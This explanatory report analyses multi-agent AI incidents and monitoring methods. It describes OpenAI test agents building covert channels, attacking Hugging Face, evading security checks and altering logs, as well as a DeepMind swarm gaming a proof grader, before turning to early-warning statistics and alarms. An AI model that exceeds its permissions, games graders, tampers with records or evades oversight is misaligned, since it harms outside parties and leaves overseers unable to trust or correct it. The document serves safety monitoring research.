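The entries "after 19 July" reflect OpenAI's account, which mentions nobody at the company noticing these signs before an alert on that date.

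The earliest sign was contact between the agents. An internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May, 46 days before the attack. On 27 June, 14 days before the attack, a security tool flagged suspicious network traffic. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the July outage, responders found that agents had taken over the repository. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or appreciate its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the May and June observations among several warnings that the company failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

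The first alert responded to network scanning, the second to an outage and the third, on 19 July, to unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository. None came from a measure of coordination. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected its own findings with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. CyberScoop reports that, in a later check, the review system OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged runs from the incident. That system did not cover these tests.

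Counting messages between agents could have given almost three days' warning, from the renewed contact on 8 July to the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. When agents have no permission to communicate, the expected count is zero, so the alert threshold can be low without causing many false alarms. Recognising messages in a busy software repository is harder, but it should have been manageable here because METR's initial inspection suggested that less than 5 per cent of the other entries in that part of Artifactory came from legitimate use.

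Erasing the first board stopped the coordination for only two days. The research model had trained while that board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for a shared channel. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. A monitor whose log began empty on 7 July would have had no record of this history.

### Coordinators and conventions

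About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and results, and the newcomer took over the work. A persistence score based on identifiers would miss this kind of succession.

The successor divided research among hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the successor. METR estimates that the successor sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5 per cent by 11 July, when it was less active and other coordinators had become more active. Anyone who measured only the share of work that one agent controlled would have seen the group become less centralised just as it turned to the attack.

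All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply. This resembles the experiment suggested earlier for synergy, in which a researcher removes the most important agents and checks whether the group collapses. It isn't a clean test, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped anyone pass.

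The agents also developed conventions. They posted HOLD to reserve a shared resource and VETO to block another agent's plan. One agent created the first personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent reinvented it about five hours later, apparently independently, and this time others replied and copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

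A search for planning words would have found only part of this coordination. Of the messages that METR could classify by content, more than half shared information or ideas, and about one in twenty were mainly about coordination. But roughly two fifths of the messages addressed a particular agent, and some agents had long exchanges about shared work. On Moltbook, by contrast, when one agent engaged with another, the other rarely engaged back. Reciprocity would probably have distinguished the two groups better than word choice.

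### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. In an early case on 9 July, one agent urged another to try a step that might permanently crash it. The second agent announced the test and never reported back, and others soon warned everyone not to repeat it. Coordinators later appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

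That agent believed it had already ruined its chance of passing by seeing the answer to its task in a forbidden way. Many others believed the same of themselves, because they expected the grader to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answer they had.

When an experiment ends an agent's own run, only the rest of the group can use the result. A lone agent could not learn from such an experiment with any amount of computing power, unless it could start copies of itself. METR thinks that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's other milestones alone, but the investigators ran no comparison to test this. The group looked for a general method of passing but never found one.

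The abandoned runs are also evidence about whether the group had a goal of its own. Agents that cared only about their own scores should have volunteered only when they had nothing to lose, whereas agents guided by the group's aim of beating the benchmark should also have volunteered when they could still pass. Many of the cases METR describes fit both explanations, because the volunteers thought they had already failed. One agent dismantled its own experiment minutes before finishing, judging that the risk to its task outweighed the value to the others. But some agents near the end of their runs accepted a meaningful risk of failing their tasks to send the group information that they themselves could never use. The evidence therefore favours a weak group goal over none, but a count of volunteers that still expected to pass would be much more convincing.

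### Joining and refusing

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR's analysis listed the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
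| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents were not simply following a coordinator's orders, and the hope of a better score was a much more common motive than loyalty to the collective.

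Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Refusals were rare. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another continued but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Agents also tried to evade automated security checks and, less often, to hide what they were doing from people.

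No agent alerted a human, so a safety system that relied on agents to report one another would have received no warning. METR searched all its records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting one. Some thought that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### How far the logs can be trusted

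METR worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, the full records of agents' actions and reasoning. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had altered. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the benchmark's grader, not people. METR may have missed subtler alterations, which would have been harder to find.

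The investigators visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total, and learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully altered logs. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. An earlier search for deception had not found the alterations.

To check the transcripts against a separate record, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. An altered or missing transcript should leave a message without a matching action, unless agents could change both records. Whether they could is uncertain, because they had administrator access to a system running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board.

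METR found no evidence that agents tried to falsify their written reasoning, even among those that were tampering with the record of their actions. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, monitors can learn a lot from reasoning logs now but should not assume that agents' written reasoning will remain candid.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific instance of the assistants deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. Using a model from another developer would have reduced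 the risk of collusion but not of ordinary error.

OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model. The first appearances in the table above are therefore only the earliest reported, and some signs may well have occurred in training weeks before.

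### Two readings of the incident

Some observers see the incident as a warning about what groups of agents may become. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) says the improvised communication is among the things that worried him most, because it helps agents form a collective and could make it easier for them to develop their own goals. He also describes an earlier case from mid-June in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They had permission to read the internet but not to write on it, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group.

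OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full hacking ability. METR adds that agents may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. On this reading, the models did what training had taught them, in an environment with many impossible tasks and a weak barrier between sandboxes. CyberScoop's account gives this reading some support, because it reports OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production settings.

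The second reading explains the agents' motives better. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample wanted information about the scoring program, and people had given them the goal of scoring well. There is little sign that the group invented an ultimate aim.

But this explanation is not very reassuring. The group chose its own intermediate goals, divided the work and selected an outside company as a target, all without human instruction. It had a great deal of autonomy over means and little over ends, so a monitor that checked only for new ultimate goals would have missed the attack. If ordinary training for persistence and teamwork produced this behaviour, other developers who train their agents the same way should expect something similar.

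### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

The DeepMind study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, was designed to observe how a large group of agents collaborates. The researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems to unsolved ones. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, which an automatic grader checked. They could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library to which the system added every accepted proof. The researchers instructed them not to cheat and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would be rejected.

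The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it turn an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement undetected. Other agents came across its false proofs in the library while looking for useful techniques and worked out how to exploit the same flaw. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted the group's false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

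Clark reports the researchers' finding that 9 per cent of the agents used the flaw readily, 5 per cent used it after hesitating, 24 per cent refused and opposed the cheating, and 62 per cent never noticed it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed permanently once an agent had a proof accepted, so honest agents saw the supply of problems run out. This put pressure on the agents that hesitated. One agent concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since the cheating agents had not been penalised.

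One objector audited the library, warned three other agents privately, demanded disqualifications and announced a boycott. Another confirmed the flaw with a test, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Other objectors and some of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run. The agents also had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author.

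The Next Web reports that the behaviour occurred again in independent runs, but neither its account nor Clark's gives a rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides better evidence that cheating spreads from agent to agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. After a cheat appeared, the share of agents that cheated on a first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents with none. Size alone had little effect, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the shared record was empty.

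On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a monitor can't assume that a group will behave the same way from one task to the next.

### What open channels made visible

OpenAI's agents built their channels in secret, whereas DeepMind's used channels that the researchers had provided and could read. The researchers could therefore see where the cheat started, how it spread and which agents opposed it. They argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to create unmonitored ones, and that operators should offer attractive channels that people can audit. The Indian Express contrasts this openness with the covert coordination against Hugging Face.

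The objectors made the cheating easier to detect. Suppose a monitor had read the logs of ten agents chosen at random from the 100 in the DeepMind group. The sample would have missed all 14 cheats about one time in five, but it would have missed all 38 agents that either cheated or objected less than 1 per cent of the time. A sudden rise in complaints is an easy indicator to monitor, provided that agents have somewhere to complain and someone reads what they write.

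The response also has to be fast. CyberScoop reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided its staff should be alerted within 30 minutes of a problem being detected. In the DeepMind run, the agents would already have got through the last conjecture by then. A group that can copy a method in minutes needs an automatic safeguard, such as a rule that suspends the library when an agent reports a flaw in the grader.

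The case for open channels is plausible but not proven. The DeepMind study, as these accounts describe it, had no comparison group without a library, and the library spread the cheat. OpenAI's models improvised boards, which is evidence that agents will make their own channels, but those models may have learned to do so in training. Even honest messages can lead agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 14 per cent of agents that saw six teammates fail went on to cheat, although all the code they could see was honest, compared with none when the record was empty.

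Messages between agents are also harder to interpret when the agents have been given a channel. Any message was suspicious in OpenAI's sandboxes, but the agents in DeepMind's experiment communicated as part of their job, so counting messages would have revealed little. When channels are open, a monitor has to examine what spreads through them and how agents respond.

### Signs of autonomy and signs of capability

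| Sign | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden method spreading through a shared store | Yes | Yes |
| Roles that no person assigned | Coordinators, recruiters, specialists | Cheats, auditors, protesters |
| Agents acting against their own score | Ended or risked their runs | Boycotted the task or quit |
| Agents policing one another | Vetoes, mostly to protect joint work | Warnings and demands for disqualification |
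| Attempts to alert people | None | Bug reports and complaints |
| Contact despite isolation | Yes | Not applicable |
| Action against outsiders | Yes | None reported |
| Results that no member could get alone | Probably, within hacking | None shown |

The first four signs appeared in both groups, and all concern autonomy, because they involve agents choosing methods, roles and rules that nobody had given them. These signs do not imply harm, since the agents that refused to cheat and organised a protest were also acting autonomously. A monitor that treated every unassigned role as a threat might shut down the only agents trying to report the problem.

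It is unclear why the two groups differed so much in reporting. DeepMind's agents had an address for complaints, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to reach a person. The models, their training and the tasks also differed. Testing OpenAI's research model with a working reporting channel would help, but the company has withdrawn that model from research use.

Neither group showed broad collective capability. OpenAI's agents probably achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, but only in hacking and in cheating on one kind of test. When DeepMind's group found the flaw, its score rose from 37 problems to 71 and its average time per accepted proof fell from about 92 seconds to 48, although its mathematical ability had not improved. A monitor that tracked only the number of solved problems would have reported a sudden leap in capability. Checking the proofs with a second grader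 without the flaw would have brought the score back to 37.

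## Fluctuations that grow before a tipping point

In both incidents, the signs appeared only after agents had begun to share a method or divide up work. An earlier sign, one that appears while the network still seems to behave normally, would give a monitor more warning. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in lakes, fish stocks and the ancient climate, which can change little for a long time and then shift abruptly. Their main idea is that a system close to such a shift recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

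### Slow recovery

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps growing on its own. For example, a group of agents might share a task list that is normally about 100 items long. If 40 extra tasks arrive one day and the agents clear half of the excess each day, 10 extra tasks remain after two days. But if a long list also leads the agents to create more tasks for one another, the excess might shrink by only a tenth each day, leaving about 32 extra tasks after two days. If this feedback gets a little stronger, the excess stops shrinking, and if it gets stronger still, the excess grows.

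Researchers call this loss of recovery critical slowing down. As Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), it should also show up in ordinary day-to-day fluctuations, so a monitor doesn't need to wait for a large shock. Let y be the system's distance from its normal state, and suppose a random shock of typical size s arrives between one observation and the next. Then

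y(next) = a · y(now) + s · e, with a = e^(−rΔt),

where r is the recovery rate, Δt is the time between observations and e is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The number a is the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one observation and the next. The variance of y is

Var(y) = s² / (1 − a²).

As the recovery rate falls towards zero, the autocorrelation approaches one and the variance grows without limit, because the effect of each shock is still present when the next ones arrive. The variance is 1.3 times s² at an autocorrelation of 0.5, about 5 times at 0.9 and about 50 times at 0.99.

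To use these formulas, a monitor removes any slow trend from the record, calculates the variance and autocorrelation over a window such as the latest 200 observations, and moves the window forward. Both quantities are needed because larger shocks, perhaps caused by the network having more customers, raise the variance but not the autocorrelation. Scheffer and colleagues caution that the results depend on how the researcher removes the trend.

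A more direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. The disturbance can be small enough not to push the system over the threshold. The test is impractical in most natural systems but would be easy in many agent networks. For example, an operator could add ten dummy tasks to the task list every Monday and record how long the list takes to return to its usual length.

Evidence from other fields is encouraging but mixed. Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and that the variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. In financial markets, which probably resemble agent networks more closely, volatility increases before some upheavals, but others follow a period of calm.

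Stronger evidence comes from *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), which describes an experiment on a whole lake. Ecologists gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and observed a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The same signals can occur near a threshold where the system changes steeply but reversibly. They indicate that small causes are starting to have large effects, but not what the system will change into.

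### Tipping points in groups of language models

Critical slowing down is relevant to agent networks only if they have tipping points. The clearest demonstration that they do is by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name, usually a single letter, from a short list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent saw the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a shared name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

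The winning name was hard to predict from single agents' first choices. In 10,000 first choices, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 5,079 times and Q 4,921 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The preference developed through the games, as agents with different histories reacted differently to success and failure.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to make the whole group switch. The "stronger" name is the one that groups tended to choose when they had no committed agents.

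| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the stronger name | Needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any outside pressure. Ashery and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The models' results are not entirely comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran their experiment three times instead of ten. But the thresholds vary so widely that a monitor could not assume one threshold for all networks.

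De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, they told one agent in a group of 50 what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, β is the agents' tendency to conform and h is their own bias. In an evenly split group without bias, a small lead of m produces an expected lead of about βm among agents that choose again. This makes β the loop gain. If β is above one, a small majority tends to grow and then sustain itself.

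A large enough majority can keep a group at an opinion that its members would otherwise reject. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after the stubborn agents left. On another topic, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. A warning that comes after the first kind of change may be too late, because removing the stubborn agents no longer reverses it. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups of Gemini agents could become stuck in this way on 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents on 30 per cent.

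The formula predicted the observed tipping points fairly well, and it also implies that a warning should precede them. When most of the group agrees, the loop gain falls to β(1 − m²), because an agent facing a large majority hardly reacts when that majority gains or loses one supporter. With β = 2 and no bias, a settled majority includes about 98 per cent of the group and the gain is only 0.17. If the agents' bias slowly turned against the majority, its support would shrink to about 85 per cent before the gain reached one and the group flipped. Fluctuations in support should grow as the gain rises towards one.

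Nobody seems to have tested this prediction in groups of language models. Ashery and colleagues found tipping points in such groups, but they report no measurements of variance or autocorrelation before a switch, so their results don't show that a monitor could have detected the switch in advance.

### A model of self-sustaining roles

Sharing a name or opinion makes agents more alike, but a patchwork AGI would need them to take on different, complementary roles. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models this differentiation mathematically and applies the model to the hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues.

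In the model, two agents meet and each chooses to go first or defer, as when two programmers want to edit the same file. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose independently, each going half the time, average only 2.5. They would do better with a signal that assigned them opposite roles.

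The signal comes from the agents' past behaviour. Each agent carries a record of its earlier choices, which Puelma Touzel calls its identity, and its partner sees a blurred version of this record. An agent goes first if it seems to have done so more often than its partner, and defers otherwise. It then adds this choice to its record.

Suppose one agent has, by luck, gone first slightly more often than the others. It will probably go first again in its next few meetings, which makes its record a clearer signal. Meanwhile, older choices fade from the record, which pulls every agent back towards having no role. Lasting roles form if the first effect is stronger than the second.

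The model includes many kinds of task, and agents can take on different roles in each. A role axis is a scale on which agents can differ, such as from always deferring to always going first when editing code. The loop gain on axis k is

Λₖ = (2β/γ) × η × (1 − ρ)/σ × μₖ.

Here β has a different meaning from the one in the opinion experiments.

| Factor | What it measures | What would raise the gain |
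|---|---|---|
| β/γ | How strongly actions shape an agent's record, relative to how fast the record fades | Longer memory |
| η | How well an agent infers its role from what it sees | More capable agents, or more observations per decision |
| 1 − ρ | How the platform pairs agents, where ρ is the correlation between partners' positions on the axis | Pairing likely leaders with likely followers |
| 1/σ | How clearly an agent sees its partner's record, where σ is the noise | Public ratings or work histories |
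| μₖ | How strongly the agents' conventions tie behaviour to this role | Higher earnings for agents that follow the convention |

Roles sustain themselves on axis k when Λₖ exceeds one, which Puelma Touzel calls ignition. Below one, any difference between agents fades unless something keeps renewing it.

For example, set β/γ, σ and μ to 1 and let each agent make one observation before deciding, which gives an η of about 0.40. If the platform pairs agents at random, ρ is 0 and the gain is about 0.80, so no lasting roles form. Suppose the operator then installs a router that tends to match leaders with followers, and ρ falls to −0.3. The gain rises to 1.04, and roles begin to sustain themselves. The agents have not changed, so testing them individually would give the same results before and after the new router. Perfect matching would double the original gain to 1.6.

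Better routing can't make up for every weakness in the agents. In this example, if η were below 0.25, even perfect matching would leave the gain below one. Puelma Touzel calls this minimum a cognitive floor. Tests of single agents could therefore help rule out ignition, but they can't detect it.

All of this comes from theory and from simulations of agents that follow simple rules and are not language models. The model assumes that agents meet often, display their records honestly and differ only through chance and experience. Puelma Touzel acknowledges that language-model agents depart from rational choice in ways nobody can describe compactly, and does not expect the theory to fit them without modification.

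Having stable roles is also far from having general capability. Puelma Touzel identifies a population with self-sustaining roles as the coordinated collective that the patchwork hypothesis describes. But the roles in the model only raise the average score in a turn-taking game from 2.5 towards 4, which a simple signal such as a traffic light could also do. As Riedl's guessing game showed, distinct roles alone do not make a group successful. Stable roles may help hold a core together, but a monitor would still need to test which problems the group can solve.

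### Predicting later changes from the spread between agents

In the model, a monitor can measure how far each agent is from the average on axis k before any role has formed. Fading memory pulls the agent back at a rate γ, while feedback pushes it away at a rate γΛₖ. The net recovery rate is γ(1 − Λₖ), which falls to zero as the gain Λₖ approaches one, just as in critical slowing down.

Random influences keep scattering the agents. If they add variance at a rate σ_ω², and recovery removes it at a rate of 2γ(1 − Λₖ) times the current variance, the two balance when the variance is

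vₖ = σ_ω² / (2γ(1 − Λₖ)).

Without feedback, the variance would be v₀ = σ_ω²/(2γ), the noise floor. Feedback with gain Λₖ multiplies the floor by 1/(1 − Λₖ). A gain of 0.5 doubles the variance, 0.9 makes it 10 times as large, and 0.99 makes it 100 times as large.

Measuring the variance between agents at one moment doesn't require a long record. The monitor would turn each agent's history into a list of numbers, much as Bridgeford and Helm did with agents' answers, and calculate the covariance matrix, which records how these numbers vary together across the group. A standard calculation then finds the axes along which the agents' variation is uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of the matrix) and the variance along each axis (its eigenvalues).

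The monitor can then turn the formula around to estimate each gain:

Λₖ = 1 − v₀/vₖ.

Suppose the variances on three axes are 10, 2 and 1.25 times the floor. The gains are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Longer memory, clearer signals or better routing would multiply all three gains by the same factor. The first axis would tip once the gains had risen by 11 per cent, the second once they had doubled and the third once they had grown fivefold. The variances would therefore show the order in which the axes would tip, and roughly how far each was from tipping, while all three still looked quiet.

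Counting roles as they appear gives less information than measuring covariances. Puelma Touzel compares two simulated networks in which one role forms when the gain on its axis reaches 1. The remaining roles later form all at once, when that gain reaches 13 in the first network and 104 in the second. Until it reaches 13, both networks have the same number of roles, and someone counting them might conclude that both had settled down. The networks' covariances differ even before the first role forms, but only by about 7 per cent on the relevant axes.

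The forecast also depends on an accurate estimate of the noise floor. If the true floor were 10 per cent higher than estimated, the gain on the first axis in the earlier example would be 0.89 instead of 0.9. On the third axis it would be 0.12 instead of 0.2, and ignition would require an eightfold increase instead of a fivefold one. The method is therefore much more reliable for the next change than for distant ones. The forecast also goes out of date as successful conventions grow stronger, though Puelma Touzel expects predictions of the general pattern to last longer than predictions of the timing.

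Roles that people assign would distort the measurement. If an operator instructs half the agents to plan and half to write code, the agents will differ widely in how much they plan or code, even without any feedback. The monitor would have to compare agents with the same instructions, or look for differences that keep growing after the operator has assigned the roles.

The method also misses changes that make agents more alike. A new shared convention moves the group's average, but the covariance only measures how agents differ from that average. To detect both kinds of change, a monitor has to track the average over time as well as the spread between agents.

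Finally, the calculation depends on access to data. A platform that keeps a reputation score or work history for each agent already has much of what is needed, but an outside monitor would need the platform's permission to use it. If agents start keeping these records themselves, the platform's operator loses the data and some of its control over the gain. Puelma Touzel suggests treating that change as a warning in itself.

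### How many agents a monitor needs

A variance estimated from a small group of agents is imprecise. If the measurements of n agents are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2/(n − 1)) of its value. For 50 agents, that is about 20 per cent.

Suppose the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The variance then rises from 2 to 2.5 times the floor, an increase of 25 per cent. The monitor compares two variance estimates, each with an error of 20 per cent, so the error on the comparison is about 29 per cent, which is larger than the increase. Detecting the increase at two standard errors would require about 320 agents.

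Changes closer to the threshold are easier to detect. When the gain rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the variance doubles, which can be detected with 50 agents. But by then the gain needs to rise only another 5 per cent to reach the threshold. Any earlier warning from a small network is very uncertain, so a fairly clear one leaves little time to act.

Detecting a change takes the most data when the tipping point is still far away. On a single axis, the variances of Puelma Touzel's two networks differ by 7 per cent. To tell the networks apart by that variance, a monitor would need more than 1,600 agents just to reduce the standard error of each estimate to half the difference. Averaging over many similar axes would help if the monitor knew which axes were similar.

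Taking more snapshots of the same agents also helps, but only if the agents have time to change between them. If an agent's record fades over about a day, its position on an axis with a gain of 0.5 takes about two days to fade. At a gain of 0.99, it takes about 100 days, so daily snapshots near the threshold mostly repeat one another. Agents that share a memory or copy one another's records provide less information than the same number of independent agents.

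### Transitions without warning

The model predicts that some transitions will be very hard to foresee. If all the role axes have equal strength, roles form on all of them at the same gain. Puelma Touzel describes this as an avalanche without warning, because no role forms early enough to signal that the others will follow. According to the variance formula, the spread between agents should still grow on every axis if the gain rises slowly. But a small error in the estimated gain then matters much more, because it could change the forecast for next week from no roles forming to all of them forming.

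An operator could spread the changes out by limiting how often agents meet in each kind of task. In one example, this made the intervals between successive roles much more even but reduced coordination efficiency by about 40 per cent. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, particularly since outsiders would bear much of the harm from an undetected transition.

Fluctuations also give less warning when the gain rises quickly, so a fast-growing platform is hardest to monitor when its growth peaks. Suppose agents' records fade over a day and the gain rises by 0.001 a day. Going from 0.9 to the threshold takes 100 days, and the system needs only about 10 days to respond at first, so its fluctuations can grow for most of that period. If the gain rises by 0.1 a day, the network crosses the threshold after one day, long before the spread between agents has had time to widen in response.

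A new orchestrator can change the gain in a single step. If the gain jumps from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight, the network never passes through 0.9, and the variance the evening before is the same as it was a month earlier. Scheffer and colleagues likewise note that early-warning signals in natural systems can't reveal a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in outside conditions.

A monitor could still detect the effects before they had fully developed. At a gain of 1.2, with records that fade over a day, small differences between agents would at first double about every three and a half days. The operator could also estimate the effect before installing the orchestrator. If the current gain is 0.7 and tests suggest that the new pairing will multiply it by 1.5, the new gain would be 1.05, which is above the threshold. It may be more useful to use the model to measure how far the gain is below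 the threshold than to wait for fluctuations to grow.

Some groups may be past the threshold from the start. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged messages about mathematics problems and political statements. The agents usually started with weak opinions and became more convinced over eight rounds. El and colleagues fitted an extended version of the Ising model, which placed the groups on the side of the threshold where order builds up by itself. Even a monitor running from the first round would have had no period below the threshold to use as a baseline.

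A group can also flip by chance while its distance from the threshold stays the same. This should happen more often in small groups, where a few unusual choices can change the majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that simulations matched deterministic predictions only above a critical group size, which differed between models. Operators who test 20 agents may therefore learn little about how 2,000 will behave.

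Chance flips also bias research on past transitions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 identical networks flip by chance, although none of the 1,000 is moving towards a tipping point. Just before flipping, each of the 20 must have drifted a long way in one direction, and a long drift raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. A researcher who studied only these 20 would find the expected rises in many of them and conclude that such rises predict flips, without learning how often they occur in networks that never flip.

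The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings demonstrated this with simulations in 2012 and compared it to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court mistakes the probability of the evidence for the probability of guilt. The eight climate changes are open to this objection because researchers chose them knowing that an abrupt change had followed. The lake experiment is much less open to it, since the ecologists chose their lake in advance and also monitored a second lake that they left alone, but they tested only one lake. Groups of language models are cheap enough to run that a researcher could push a hundred of them slowly towards a tipping point, leave another hundred alone and compare the fluctuations in both.

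## Turning indicators into an alarm

Every indicator rises and falls for unimportant reasons, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to act on. Factories have the same problem in detecting when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. A rule that statisticians devised for this in the 1950s also suits agent networks.

### Adding up small deviations

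The simplest alarm sounds when a single value passes a limit. It catches big jumps, but a modest rise can last for months without passing the limit. The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. The monitor estimates the indicator's normal mean, μ₀, from a baseline period and then calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k),

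where x_t is the latest value and k is a small allowance. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h, and S then restarts from zero. The allowance drains the sum in normal periods. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet spell doesn't delay a later alarm.

For example, agents in a network might normally exchange 100 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 20. If k is 10 and h is 100, then daily counts of 115, 130, 125, 140, 135 and 120 over the next six days bring the sum to 5, 25, 40, 70, 95 and 105. The alarm sounds on the sixth day, even though no day's count was more than two standard deviations above normal.

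A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table gives approximate averages for an indicator whose values are independent and follow a bell curve, with an allowance of half a standard deviation.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Periods between false alarms | Periods to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |
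| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

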